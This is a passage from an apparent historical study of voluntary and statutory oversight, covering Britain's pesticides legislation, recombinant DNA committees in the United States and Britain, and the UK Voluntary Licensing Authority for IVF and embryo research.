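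Both objections concerned how the industry dealt with hold-outs, not the safety checks themselves. The industry had no legal power to stop hold-outs, so its members had agreed to cut off their supplies, which is the kind of agreement that competition law exists to prevent. High compliance was no defence against this objection and probably strengthened it, since a boycott that covers almost the whole market restricts competition more than one that covers half of it.

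### Why ministers legislated

In February 1983 Peggy Fenner, a junior agriculture minister, described uncleared imports as "limited in scale" (Hansard, 1983). Later that year ministers rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation that the government take reserve powers over pesticides, and said the scheme was operating effectively. On 10 May 1984 the Minister of Agriculture, Michael Jopling, announced that the government would give the arrangements statutory force (Hansard, 1984).

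Ministers consistently cited uncleared imports as a reason for legislating. Fenner told MPs in June that the scheme had not fully controlled them and that "for this reason" the government had decided to legislate (Hansard, 1984). Introducing the bill's second reading in November, Lord Belstead, the agriculture minister in the Lords, said that pressure from uncleared imports and the Commission's criticism had first led to the decision. He described suppliers caught between an agreement to sell only cleared products and customers who wanted cheaper foreign ones, a position he called "not really tenable" (Hansard, 1984).

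European law deserves more weight than the other pressure. Imports had troubled the scheme since the early 1960s, but a boycott had twice allowed ministers to manage without a statute. They lost that boycott in 1983. But the Commission never demanded an Act. One ministry official told Russell that Britain could have "seen the EC off" with a firm answer, and civil servants considered whether regulations under existing laws would be enough. European law explains why some public control had to replace the private one, but a much shorter bill would have met that need.

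Environmental criticism helps to explain why the bill went further. In 1979 the Royal Commission complained that no policy existed to keep pesticide use to a minimum, and questioned whether controls on sale could prevent misuse in the field. Ministers took four years to answer its report and then refused the powers it proposed. But once officials had to review the law for another reason, they concluded that existing statutes did not adequately protect the environment from pesticides. Russell believes that this tipped the decision towards a full Act. Much of her evidence comes from the officials who did the review, and they may have overestimated their influence, but the content of the bill supports their account. Forthcoming European rules on residues in food also favoured a full Act, because the ministry's lawyers advised that existing food law could not cover them.

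Public concern about secrecy had little influence on the decision. In 1983 the government still called a guarantee of confidentiality essential to the scheme. Jopling did not admit until October 1984, when the bill was already in preparation, that the procedures had "done good only by stealth" and lacked public credibility as a result. Secrecy between companies mattered far more. The ministry's promise to protect each maker's data had helped to win the industry's co-operation, but it also prevented importers from clearing identical products legally.

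The manufacturers' association lobbied for a statute once it could no longer discipline the trade. Multinational companies were used to compulsory registration abroad and mostly agreed, while firms that sold only in Britain feared that a law would help importers compete with them. The Opposition also supported the bill, so ministers risked little by introducing it. No poisoning disaster forced the change. In March 1985 the minister John MacGregor praised the industry's safety record and put deaths at roughly two or three a year (Hansard, 1985).

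### What the Act and the Regulations added

*The Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986* (UK Government, 1986) put into practice the powers that Part III of the Food and Environment Protection Act 1985 gave ministers. Ministers made the Regulations on 29 August 1986, and the Regulations took effect in stages from October 1986 to January 1988.

The largest change was that the rules applied to everyone. Under the scheme, a dealer who sold an uncleared pesticide broke at most an agreement with other firms. The new system made it an offence for anyone to sell a pesticide without approval. Ministers could review, alter or withdraw an approval. They could also set legal limits on residues in food and control how farmers stored and applied pesticides, which the voluntary scheme had left largely to the label. A defence of "due diligence" protected people who had taken proper steps to avoid an offence.

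Belstead promised that from 1 January 1985 imports identical to an already cleared product would have a separate, quick clearance procedure, free of charge. The ministry could introduce it without waiting for the Act, so this part of the dispute with the Commission had never required legislation.

The new law also combined the test of safety with the test of whether a product worked, which created a backlog. The Labour peer Lord Melchett understood that about 3,000 products had safety clearance but only 600 or 700 had approval for effectiveness. Belstead replied that officials would test all new products immediately and deal with the others as their clearances came up for review. Most older pesticides therefore entered the statutory system based on their voluntary clearance.

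The bill provided powers of entry for enforcement, and ministers planned 16 extra staff at the ministry and 18 at the Health and Safety Executive. Lord Stodart, a farmer and former agriculture minister, thought this rather few to watch every farm and store that held pesticides. Manufacturers seeking approval would pay fees towards the cost of assessment. The advisory committee gained a statutory basis, and ministers had to consult it on approvals. The secretariat of its present-day counterpart is at the Health and Safety Executive, according to the government's page *UK Expert Committee on Pesticides (ECP)*.

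The Act allowed ministers to disclose some of the data that supported an approval. Belstead distinguished between letting the public judge a hazard and giving a rival the test results it needed to win approval for a copy. Access to older data took longer. In December 1997 Farmers Weekly's *In brief* (1997) reported that the ministry was backing another bill to open up information on pesticides that the government had evaluated before 1986.

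## Recombinant DNA committees in the United States and Britain

The scientists who invented genetic engineering asked for oversight before it had hurt anyone, whereas the British government turned to voluntary schemes for medicines and pesticides after they had killed people. In the mid-1970s the United States and Britain each responded to the scientists with an expert committee that had no legal powers. Britain soon backed its committee with a legal duty on laboratories, but Congress never did the same for the American one.

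### The pause and the Asilomar conference

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different organisms, and insert this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and how Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

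Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned that colleagues in California had combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. Those still present on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the danger. The Academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint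 an advisory committee and draw up guidelines.

Scientists observed the pause universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It restricted them fairly little, since it covered only certain experiments and the group planned a conference within months to decide what should follow. They also remained free to make commercial plans. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes. Few of the scientists who met the following February seem to have known about the application.

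About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by warning them that if they failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to. He also ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses, which left the scientists with the technical question of laboratory safety.

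The scientists agreed to match precautions to hazard. Physical containment meant barriers in the laboratory. Biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside it. Most work could restart under these conditions, but a few experiments would have to wait. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government would insist on a say. One lawyer suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks the panel made the scientists more determined to finish setting the rules themselves. The next day only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. Among them were James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, and Joshua Lederberg, who had worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing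 into legislation".

The new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the 1975 Asilomar conference closed and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Guidelines backed by grants

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory for harmless organisms, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he preferred guidelines to law because scientists would accept them more readily and because NIH could revise them as knowledge grew. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that an agency that funded the research should not also police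 it.

Revision was slower than Fredrickson had hoped. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, argued that the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for changing them. Any proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. NIH did not introduce substantially looser guidelines until January 1979. The new guidelines set out a procedure for further changes and gave researchers' institutions more responsibility for interpreting and enforcing the rules.

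The threat to withhold grants applied to most researchers, because most of the money for this work in the 1970s was federal. But NIH had to learn of a breach first, and a case at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that this was hard. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher there, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. Yi recounts that Ullrich's colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February and studied the clones for several more weeks before destroying them. The matter came out later that year, when rumours reached a reporter and the university investigated.

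NIH punished a more serious breach severely. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for the inherited blood disease thalassaemia with recombinant DNA. He had no authorisation. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH staff to investigate and did not ask the advisory committee to judge the case. The group found that Cline had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules on human experiments. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. Walters calls them "rather harsh". Because the rules were grant conditions, NIH could act against an American scientist for work done abroad, which a national law might not have allowed.

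Grant conditions did not apply to companies, as critics complained at an NIH hearing in 1976. That June, Stanley Cohen, one of the two inventors named in Stanford's patent application, said the university would require firms that licensed the technique to comply. Stanford's licensing manager had conceded to NIH that patents were not the main safeguard against misuse.

Accounts differ on how far companies had to follow the NIH safety rules. The National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, and other agencies used their powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Walters, who had inside knowledge of the committee, describes firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitting their proposals voluntarily in 1980 and 1981. His account fits better with the activity in Congress, where one House bill was mainly intended to extend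 the rules to private work.

The firms that came forward wanted to make products such as insulin in large quantities, and clearance from the country's leading expert body could reassure the public and nervous local officials. The firms also wanted to protect trade secrets, so the committee, which had always met in public, had to decide whether to close its meetings when discussing a company's process. Fredrickson urged the members to accept the task until the FDA could develop its own expertise. He was later pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between laboratory and factory.

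### Why the federal bills failed

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, a temporary measure meant mainly to stop cities and states from setting their own rules. More ambitious proposals soon replaced it. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that a bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy seemed likely for a time to create a commission for biology like those that regulated atomic energy. The milder House bill was a two-year interim measure that would have applied the safety requirements of the NIH guidelines to all research, public or private, according to Burke Zimmerman, who prepared a discussion paper on it for the subcommittee on health (*The Recombinant DNA Act*).

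Few people disputed that companies should follow the same rules as universities. The argument was over whether a federal law should override local ones. Scientists feared that cities would pass differing ordinances, some of them bans. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Harvard lobbied for a strong override clause and withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened the clause. Paul Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee, restored the clause in a new draft. Kennedy's bill had no such clause.

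Meanwhile the alarm was fading. In 1977 experts at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain that laboratories used, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Some scientists who had first raised the alarm now lobbied against the strictest provisions, and the journalist Walter Sullivan noted the irony that the bills were advancing just as these scientists changed their minds (Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*). Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. Xconomy attributes the bills' final failure partly to a feud between Rogers and the chairman of the full committee, Harley Staggers.

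The change in scientific opinion is the most important of these causes, because it removed the reason for urgency and led eminent witnesses to oppose the bills. But it could stop the bills only because Congress had not already acted. A law looked likely for much of 1977, but the quarrel over local rules delayed it. A simpler bill that extended the guidelines to companies without creating a new commission might have passed that spring.

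NIH also made a law seem less necessary by broadening its committee's membership. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, asked Fredrickson to bring in members from outside science. Fredrickson doubted that they would grasp the technical questions, but he came to welcome them when they calmed the political dispute. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chair. In Walters's view, an unspoken bargain followed in which politicians let the more representative committee remain the main overseer.

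Laboratory evidence was only one reason for the relaxation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that an advisory committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of scientists, pressed NIH to loosen its rules. Its members pointed out that French researchers could already do experiments with viral DNA in a moderate-security laboratory, while the American rules required the highest level. In January 1978 American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and NIH adopted most of their advice that December. European scientists had designed an experiment to test this by exposing mouse cells to recombinant DNA from a mouse virus. The results, which the European committee discussed in 1980, showed that none of the recombinants was as infective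 as the virus's own DNA. NIH had relaxed its rules before this evidence was complete, but three decades of research without a new epidemic germ suggest that it was right.

### Cambridge makes its own law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law on recombinant DNA work while Congress was still debating the issue. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for the work, and a local newspaper reported the controversy among Harvard's scientists. The city council held two crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, on 7 July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. They also created a city review board.

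The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. Its members unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead safely under rules slightly stricter than NIH's (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*). In February 1977 the council voted unanimously to write almost all the recommendations into law. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been the work's fiercest opponent, voted in favor. One requirement was that any institution planning to use the technique, whoever paid for the work, prepare a manual of its safety procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977).

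Cambridge had several advantages over Congress. Its council had only a handful of laboratories to regulate, the city already had a health commissioner to enforce the rules, and no lower authority could complain of being overridden. The council also finished in about eight months, before expert opinion had shifted. State governments had more difficulty. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but biologists lobbied against it, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 because he said it restricted academic freedom.

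When the Cambridge city council extended its recombinant DNA rules in 1981, councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Biotechnology companies still gathered in the city's Kendall Square. Cambridge Day, in its coverage of the debate's fiftieth anniversary, credits the ordinance with that boom. Clear rules may well have attracted investors, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were next door and would have drawn companies anyway. The city still has a biosafety committee, whose members include the health commissioner and at least three people appointed by the city manager (Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022)).

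### The American committee and gene therapy

By about 1982 the NIH committee had almost finished the job the Asilomar scientists had given it, and local institutions handled most of the remaining checks. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers had wanted to abolish the committee and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

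Gene therapy then gave the committee a new purpose. In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on putting new genes into patients. It suggested adapting the committee to review such experiments. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how the committee took on the work in stages over 1983 and 1984. A subcommittee would examine each proposed trial, and the full committee would then make a recommendation. Walters chaired the subcommittee, which drew up questions that every researcher had to answer. In 1990 NIH researchers carried out the first authorised experiment to transfer genes into a patient.

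This time a regulator with legal powers, the FDA, also had to approve any test of a gene therapy on people, so researchers faced two reviews of the same trial. The FDA's staff built up expertise in the early 1990s, but they reviewed applications in private, while the committee did so in public. In 1996 the director of NIH, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee. The American Society for Microbiology and others objected, and NIH compromised. The committee continued to discuss novel trials in public, but from 1997 the FDA alone decided whether to approve them.

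In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had reviewed and approved that trial in 1995, so its loss of the approval role cannot explain his death. The case shows that expert review before a trial cannot replace close monitoring once the trial begins. Fredrickson expected stricter rules for human research to follow, especially on researchers' financial interests.

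Changes in research funding had also weakened the committee's leverage. Between 1986 and 1995, federal spending on health research nearly doubled, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's spending tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The federal share of the two combined fell from just over half to about 42%, so the threat to withhold grants covered a shrinking part of the field. The committee still reached many company trials, because the guidelines applied to universities that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and companies often ran their trials there. Walters thought such a public committee would suit other new techniques, including xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people.

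NIH, by contrast, reduced its committee's role. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body linked to the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the committee's work and recommended that it examine individual trials only in exceptional cases. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises the director on emerging biotechnologies in general. The FDA had by then largely absorbed the committee's approval work. The guidelines for laboratory work remain in force as a condition of NIH funding, not by statute.

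### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

British officials reacted to the 1974 letter within weeks. The Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, told its staff to observe the pause. A working party under Lord Ashby concluded that the new technique promised great benefits if scientists took proper precautions. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote a code of practice.

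Williams's group recommended a voluntary scheme and a legal duty at the same time. Laboratories would agree to do experiments only with the knowledge and consent of a central advisory group, which could start work at once. Ministers would also make regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requiring laboratories to notify the advisory group before they began experiments. Fred Mulley, the education secretary, accepted the plan in August 1976 and said that the scheme would be voluntary "in the first instance" (Hansard (1976)). The committees on medicines and pesticides had also begun as temporary arrangements, but in this case Mulley already had an Act under which to make the scheme compulsory.

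His successor, Shirley Williams, named the first members of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group that December (Hansard (1976)). Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, who ran a scientific foundation, chaired it. Most of the other twelve were scientists or doctors, and two worked for the companies Beechams and ICI. She promised more members to represent employees, and the completed group included representatives of the public and nominees of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions. Unions had pressed for a role from early on, and in December 1975 an MP had asked ministers how the Williams working party would consult the TUC and the scientific staff's union (Hansard (1975)). Britain's group therefore had lay members two years before NIH broadened its committee.

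NIH's experts wrote detailed categories for researchers to apply, whereas the British group considered experiments case by case and gave more responsibility to each laboratory's safety committee. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that the British code required stricter physical containment but included less about biological containment.

Companies had to show their plans to the group for case-by-case review, and commercial secrecy soon caused trouble. In December 1977 the members agreed to try a new procedure for six months. If the chairman accepted that a proposal was commercially sensitive, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality would see it. The TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and had not signed the declaration by January 1978. An MP accused Wolstenholme of banning them from the group. Williams replied that most proposals would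 still go to everyone (Hansard (1978)). The dispute exposed a conflict inside the group, because signing would have prevented the union members from telling the people they represented about the risks in confidential proposals.

The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations took effect on 1 August 1978, two years after Mulley's announcement. John Grant, a junior employment minister, blamed the delay on "extensive consultation" (Hansard, 1978). The regulations required anyone who planned genetic manipulation to notify both the group and the Health and Safety Executive. They gave the group no power to forbid an experiment, but its advice gained legal weight. The Executive's inspectors could already enforce the general safety duties in the 1974 Act, and once they knew where the work was happening, they could use the group's guidance to judge whether an employer was meeting those duties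 (Taylor, *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*).

Notification covered only the making of modified organisms, not their later use in a factory or release into the environment. Grant argued that the Act's general duties dealt with those hazards.

Perceived risk fell in Britain too. The group relaxed its guidelines, and in 1980 it was reviewing them again. A minister assured MPs that the experiments would remain subject to the 1974 Act whatever the group decided (Hansard (1980)). In 1983 the government began consulting on the group's future. When the education minister Peter Brooke announced its abolition, he told MPs that experts now thought the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). He also mentioned the growth of large-scale industrial processes, for which a group attached to the research councils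 had become a poor fit.

A new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, under the Health and Safety Commission, took over when the old members' terms expired on 29 February 1984. Its first chairman was Sir Robert Williams, whose working party had designed the original system. The committee mainly advised on safety at work, though other ministers could refer questions to it. According to Taylor, its members came from employers and unions, with added scientific and medical experts, but he does not mention any who represented the public. The move may therefore have narrowed the range of views represented, though it brought the advice closer to the inspectors.

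The absorbed committee then repeated the earlier pattern of voluntary oversight followed by regulation. Companies began to use modified organisms on a large scale, and from 1986 researchers around the world began to release them into the environment. The 1978 regulations covered neither activity, so the Executive set up voluntary notification for both and asked its advisory committee to review each proposed release. In 1989 ministers made new regulations, again under the 1974 Act. *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* (UK Government, 1989) required at least 90 days' notice of a release, made the long-standing guidance on risk assessment and local safety committees legally binding, and dropped advance notice for low-risk industrial work. Taylor, who was the committee's secretary and so had reason to think well of it, judged the voluntary arrangements successful, but reported that concern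 for public confidence was one reason for the review that produced the new regulations.

### Why Britain had a law to use

The contrast between the two countries owes much to luck. Before the 1974 Act, British safety law dealt mainly with factories and left millions of workers uncovered. The Act placed duties on every employer and protected the public as well as staff. It came into force in 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference. If the alarm over recombinant DNA had come five years earlier, British ministers would also have needed a new statute, and they might have waited as long for it as they did for the pesticides statute.

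The United States had passed a workplace safety law in 1970, and one of the lawyers at Asilomar had raised the prospect of using it, but it was a poorer fit. It protected employees but not a laboratory's neighbours, and it did not itself cover state employees, including the staff of state universities. Federal officials also examined the government's power to prevent the spread of infectious disease, but to use it they would have had to argue that organisms that had harmed nobody might cause an epidemic. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reported that an interagency task force recommended comprehensive new legislation instead. Congress would therefore have had to settle every disputed question at once, including who would regulate and whether cities could go further.

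The order of events in 1978 is the best evidence that an existing law made the difference. By the Ascot meeting in January, most experts thought the danger much smaller than they had in 1975. This change of opinion helped to defeat the bills in the United States. The British regulations still came into force that August, because ministers needed only to complete a consultation and lay the rules before Parliament. Ministers were also asking for much less than Kennedy. When experts doubt the danger, a duty to send in a form is easier to defend than a new commission.

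After the alarm passed, each country kept the legal framework it had built. American companies that took no NIH money remained free of the guidelines unless they worked somewhere like Cambridge, Massachusetts, or made products that another agency regulated. In Britain the 1974 Act still applied to every laboratory, and the government could tighten the rules for dangerous work while relaxing the rest. The Health and Safety Executive must now consent before anyone starts contained work with medium- or high-risk modified organisms, while negligible-risk work requires only notification of the premises, according to its *GMOs and the law*.

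## The UK Voluntary Licensing Authority for IVF and embryo research

British ministers could regulate genetic engineering in 1978 because Parliament had already passed a law on hazards at work. That law was little help with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a woman's eggs in a laboratory and place the resulting embryos in her womb. Critics objected to making human embryos outside the body, and above all to scientists experimenting on embryos and then destroying them. Few worried about the laboratory hazards that the law covered.

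The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee took evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). Some people thought an embryo had the rights of a person from conception, while others thought it was a cluster of cells, and neither side was likely to persuade the other. Warnock therefore looked for a rule both could accept without deciding when a person begins.

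The committee proposed to allow research until 14 days after fertilisation. Members had also considered day 5 and day 11, when an embryo starts and finishes implanting in the womb. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, argued for 14 because the primitive streak, the first sign of the brain and spinal cord, appears at about that point. Once it has formed, the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members rejected the proposal because they opposed all embryo research. Critics on both sides called the line arbitrary, since an embryo hardly changes between day 13 and day 15. But the limit did not restrict researchers at the time, because they could keep embryos alive for only about a week, and nobody came close to 14 days until 2016. This made the rule very easy for a voluntary body to enforce.

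The committee published its report in July 1984 with 63 recommendations. In a 2023 talk reported by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign for embryo research, the embryo researcher Peter Braude highlighted the recommendations that the law should give embryos some protection, that Parliament should legislate rather than rely on guidance, and that a statutory body should license both fertility treatment and research.

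### A licensing body without a law

Parliament's first reaction was hostile. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the debates of October and November 1984 opposed embryo research, and the Earl of Halsbury compared it to murder. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) use archives to show how quickly the scientific establishment responded. Johnson had campaigned for embryo research, but the documents support the paper's main points.

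On 6 November, less than a week after the Lords debate, an official at the Medical Research Council (MRC) wrote a hasty memo. The council's advisers wanted to join the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in setting up voluntary licensing until a law was passed. The college's president, M. C. Macnaughton, was alarmed by the strength of feeling among the peers. The official also reported hearing that Norman Fowler, the cabinet minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure to halt the research and was likely to ask both bodies to start regulating themselves urgently. A week later, the leaders of the two bodies agreed to recommend a voluntary authority. Newspapers reported the plan on 23 January 1985, and the Voluntary Licensing Authority began work in March.

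The authority had 13 members (Hansard, 1985). Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists each nominated four members, all of them doctors or scientists. The two bodies jointly chose four more: a psychologist, a theologian, the actress Susan Hampshire, and Sir Cecil Clothier, a lawyer and former parliamentary ombudsman.

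The authority was close to the people it oversaw. McLaren, who had sat on Warnock's committee, ran an MRC laboratory. She and Macnaughton were members of the new authority, and both joined the group of scientists who lobbied MPs that spring against a ban. When the lobbyists asked the MRC for administrative help, it gave them a Dr Keith Gibson. The authority's secretary was a K. I. Gibson from MRC headquarters, presumably the same man. Opponents of embryo research had good reason to doubt that the authority would ever refuse the scientists anything important.

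The authority licensed both clinics that offered IVF and research projects that used human eggs, sperm or embryos. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue, describes the procedure. Centres applied for a licence, and researchers had to include specific proposals. Members normally visited the centre before the authority decided. Licensed researchers had to observe Warnock's 14-day limit. The authority also considered whether researchers could get the same result without human embryos.

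The authority was cheap to run. It cost £82,000 in 1985–86 and expected to spend £79,000 the following year, according to Hansard (1986). The MRC paid for it from its government grant, and the college agreed to pay a share. Ministers kept their distance in public, although Fowler had apparently wanted such a body. When an MP asked about the authority's first annual report, the health minister replied only that his department had "noted with interest" its contents (Hansard (1986)). The authority named the licensed centres in its annual reports. It had published six of these by 1991, along with a separate account of the research it had licensed up to 1989 (Wellcome Collection, *Interim Licensing Authority for Human In Vitro Fertilisation and Embryology*).

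### Ian Craft and the limit on embryos

The authority had more trouble with treatment than with research. Its guidelines limited clinics to transferring three embryos to a woman at a time, or four in exceptional cases. Transferring more embryos makes pregnancy more likely, but it also makes triplets and quadruplets more likely, and they are often born dangerously early. Ian Craft, who ran the IVF clinic at the Humana Hospital Wellington, a private hospital in London, thought doctors should decide the number for each patient. He transferred more than the guidelines allowed, and the authority objected.

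Craft, the hold-out in IVF, was one of the most accomplished people in the field. *Ian Craft*, an obituary by Warren (2019), credits him with Europe's first IVF twins, born in 1982 at the Royal Free Hospital, where he was a professor. He co-wrote an influential paper on a drug that stopped women ovulating before doctors could collect their eggs. In 1986 he achieved Britain's first birth through gamete intrafallopian transfer (GIFT), in which the doctor puts eggs and sperm into the fallopian tube so that fertilisation happens inside the body. Unlike the importers who held out in the pesticide trade, whom the big manufacturers could treat as rogues, Craft could argue that he knew more about treating infertility than most of the authority's members.

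The authority could withdraw a clinic's licence and leave its name out of the annual report, but neither step had any legal effect, and the clinic could go on treating patients. Losing approval might embarrass its doctors and discourage colleagues from referring patients, but a private clinic with a famous director could attract patients without referrals. Many of those patients had been through several failed treatments and were paying for each attempt. Some would have thought that a doctor who offered extra embryos gave them a better chance, so defying the authority might even have helped a clinic's business.

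The legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery wrote in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* (1991) that the authority had struggled with practitioners "sufficiently confident of the rightness of their activities to disregard peer pressure". He expected the new Act to prevent this, while considerably restricting such doctors' freedom.

Researchers had stronger reasons to comply. Many depended on the MRC, which could refuse to fund unlicensed work. They also had a shared interest in behaving well, because one scandal could have given their opponents the votes for a ban. Lord Ennals, a former health secretary who supported the research, praised the scientists' "deep sense of responsibility" in the Lords in January 1988 (Hansard (1988)). The only barriers to some experiments were conscience and the authority's guidelines. Two years later Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told MPs that there was no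 law on embryo research, so a scientist could legally try to clone a person or create a hybrid of human and animal (Hansard).

### Enoch Powell's bill

On 5 December 1984, while the MRC and the college were setting up their authority, the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. As health minister in 1963, he had relied on a voluntary committee to make new medicines safer. His bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to place it in a particular woman's womb. It would also have required doctors to get the health secretary's permission to fertilise an egg outside the body, and ended all embryo research.

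The Commons approved Powell's bill in principle on 15 February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Newspapers had been reporting the plan for a voluntary authority for three weeks, but it had evidently reassured few of the MPs who voted. Powell's supporters objected to embryo research itself rather than to how scientists supervised it, so licences from a panel of doctors could not meet their objection.

Braude and his Cambridge colleagues Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt had just begun a five-year MRC programme, much of which the bill would have made illegal. They had been writing to MPs and newspapers since November, at first without much help from the MRC, which wanted to keep a low profile. The MRC became more active after the vote. Scientists wrote briefings for MPs and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night while sympathetic members dealt with amendments. Opponents of the bill then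 made long speeches to stop it reaching a final vote, and on 7 June Powell failed to win the extra time he needed. In November the campaigners formed a permanent lobby called Progress, which soon had the support of disability charities.

Parliamentary procedure had saved embryo research but might not do so again, and other backbenchers kept introducing bills against it. In 1987 the journalist Andrew Veitch reported in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs would give an embryo the rights of a human being. That figure was probably too high, because fewer than half of all MPs had voted on Powell's bill and committed opponents were the most likely to turn up. But the scientists could not count on support from the MPs who had not voted. *Milestones in IVF*, published by Bourn Hall, the clinic founded by the IVF pioneers Patrick Steptoe and Robert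 Edwards, recalls a real fear that both IVF and embryo research would stop unless Parliament passed an Act.

Embryo researchers therefore had a stronger reason to want a regulator than the firms and scientists in earlier cases. Drug companies had wanted public trust, and pesticide makers had wanted a law that bound their competitors. American biologists could fight the recombinant DNA bills because fear of the technique was fading. Embryo researchers could not wait for opposition to fade in the same way, because safe experiments can show that a bacterium is harmless but cannot settle whether an embryo is a person. Without a law that expressly allowed their work, they would have faced a new attempt to ban it every time an opponent won parliamentary time for a bill.

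### How the scientists changed the argument

Powell opposed research on embryos but approved of testing them for serious inherited diseases. Doctors hoped to remove a cell or two from an IVF embryo, test the cells for such a disease and transfer only unaffected embryos. The technique, now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis, did not yet work in humans. Powell insisted that his bill would allow the test. Roy Cunningham, a health department official, at first agreed, but then warned that doctors could not develop it without further research, which the bill might prohibit.

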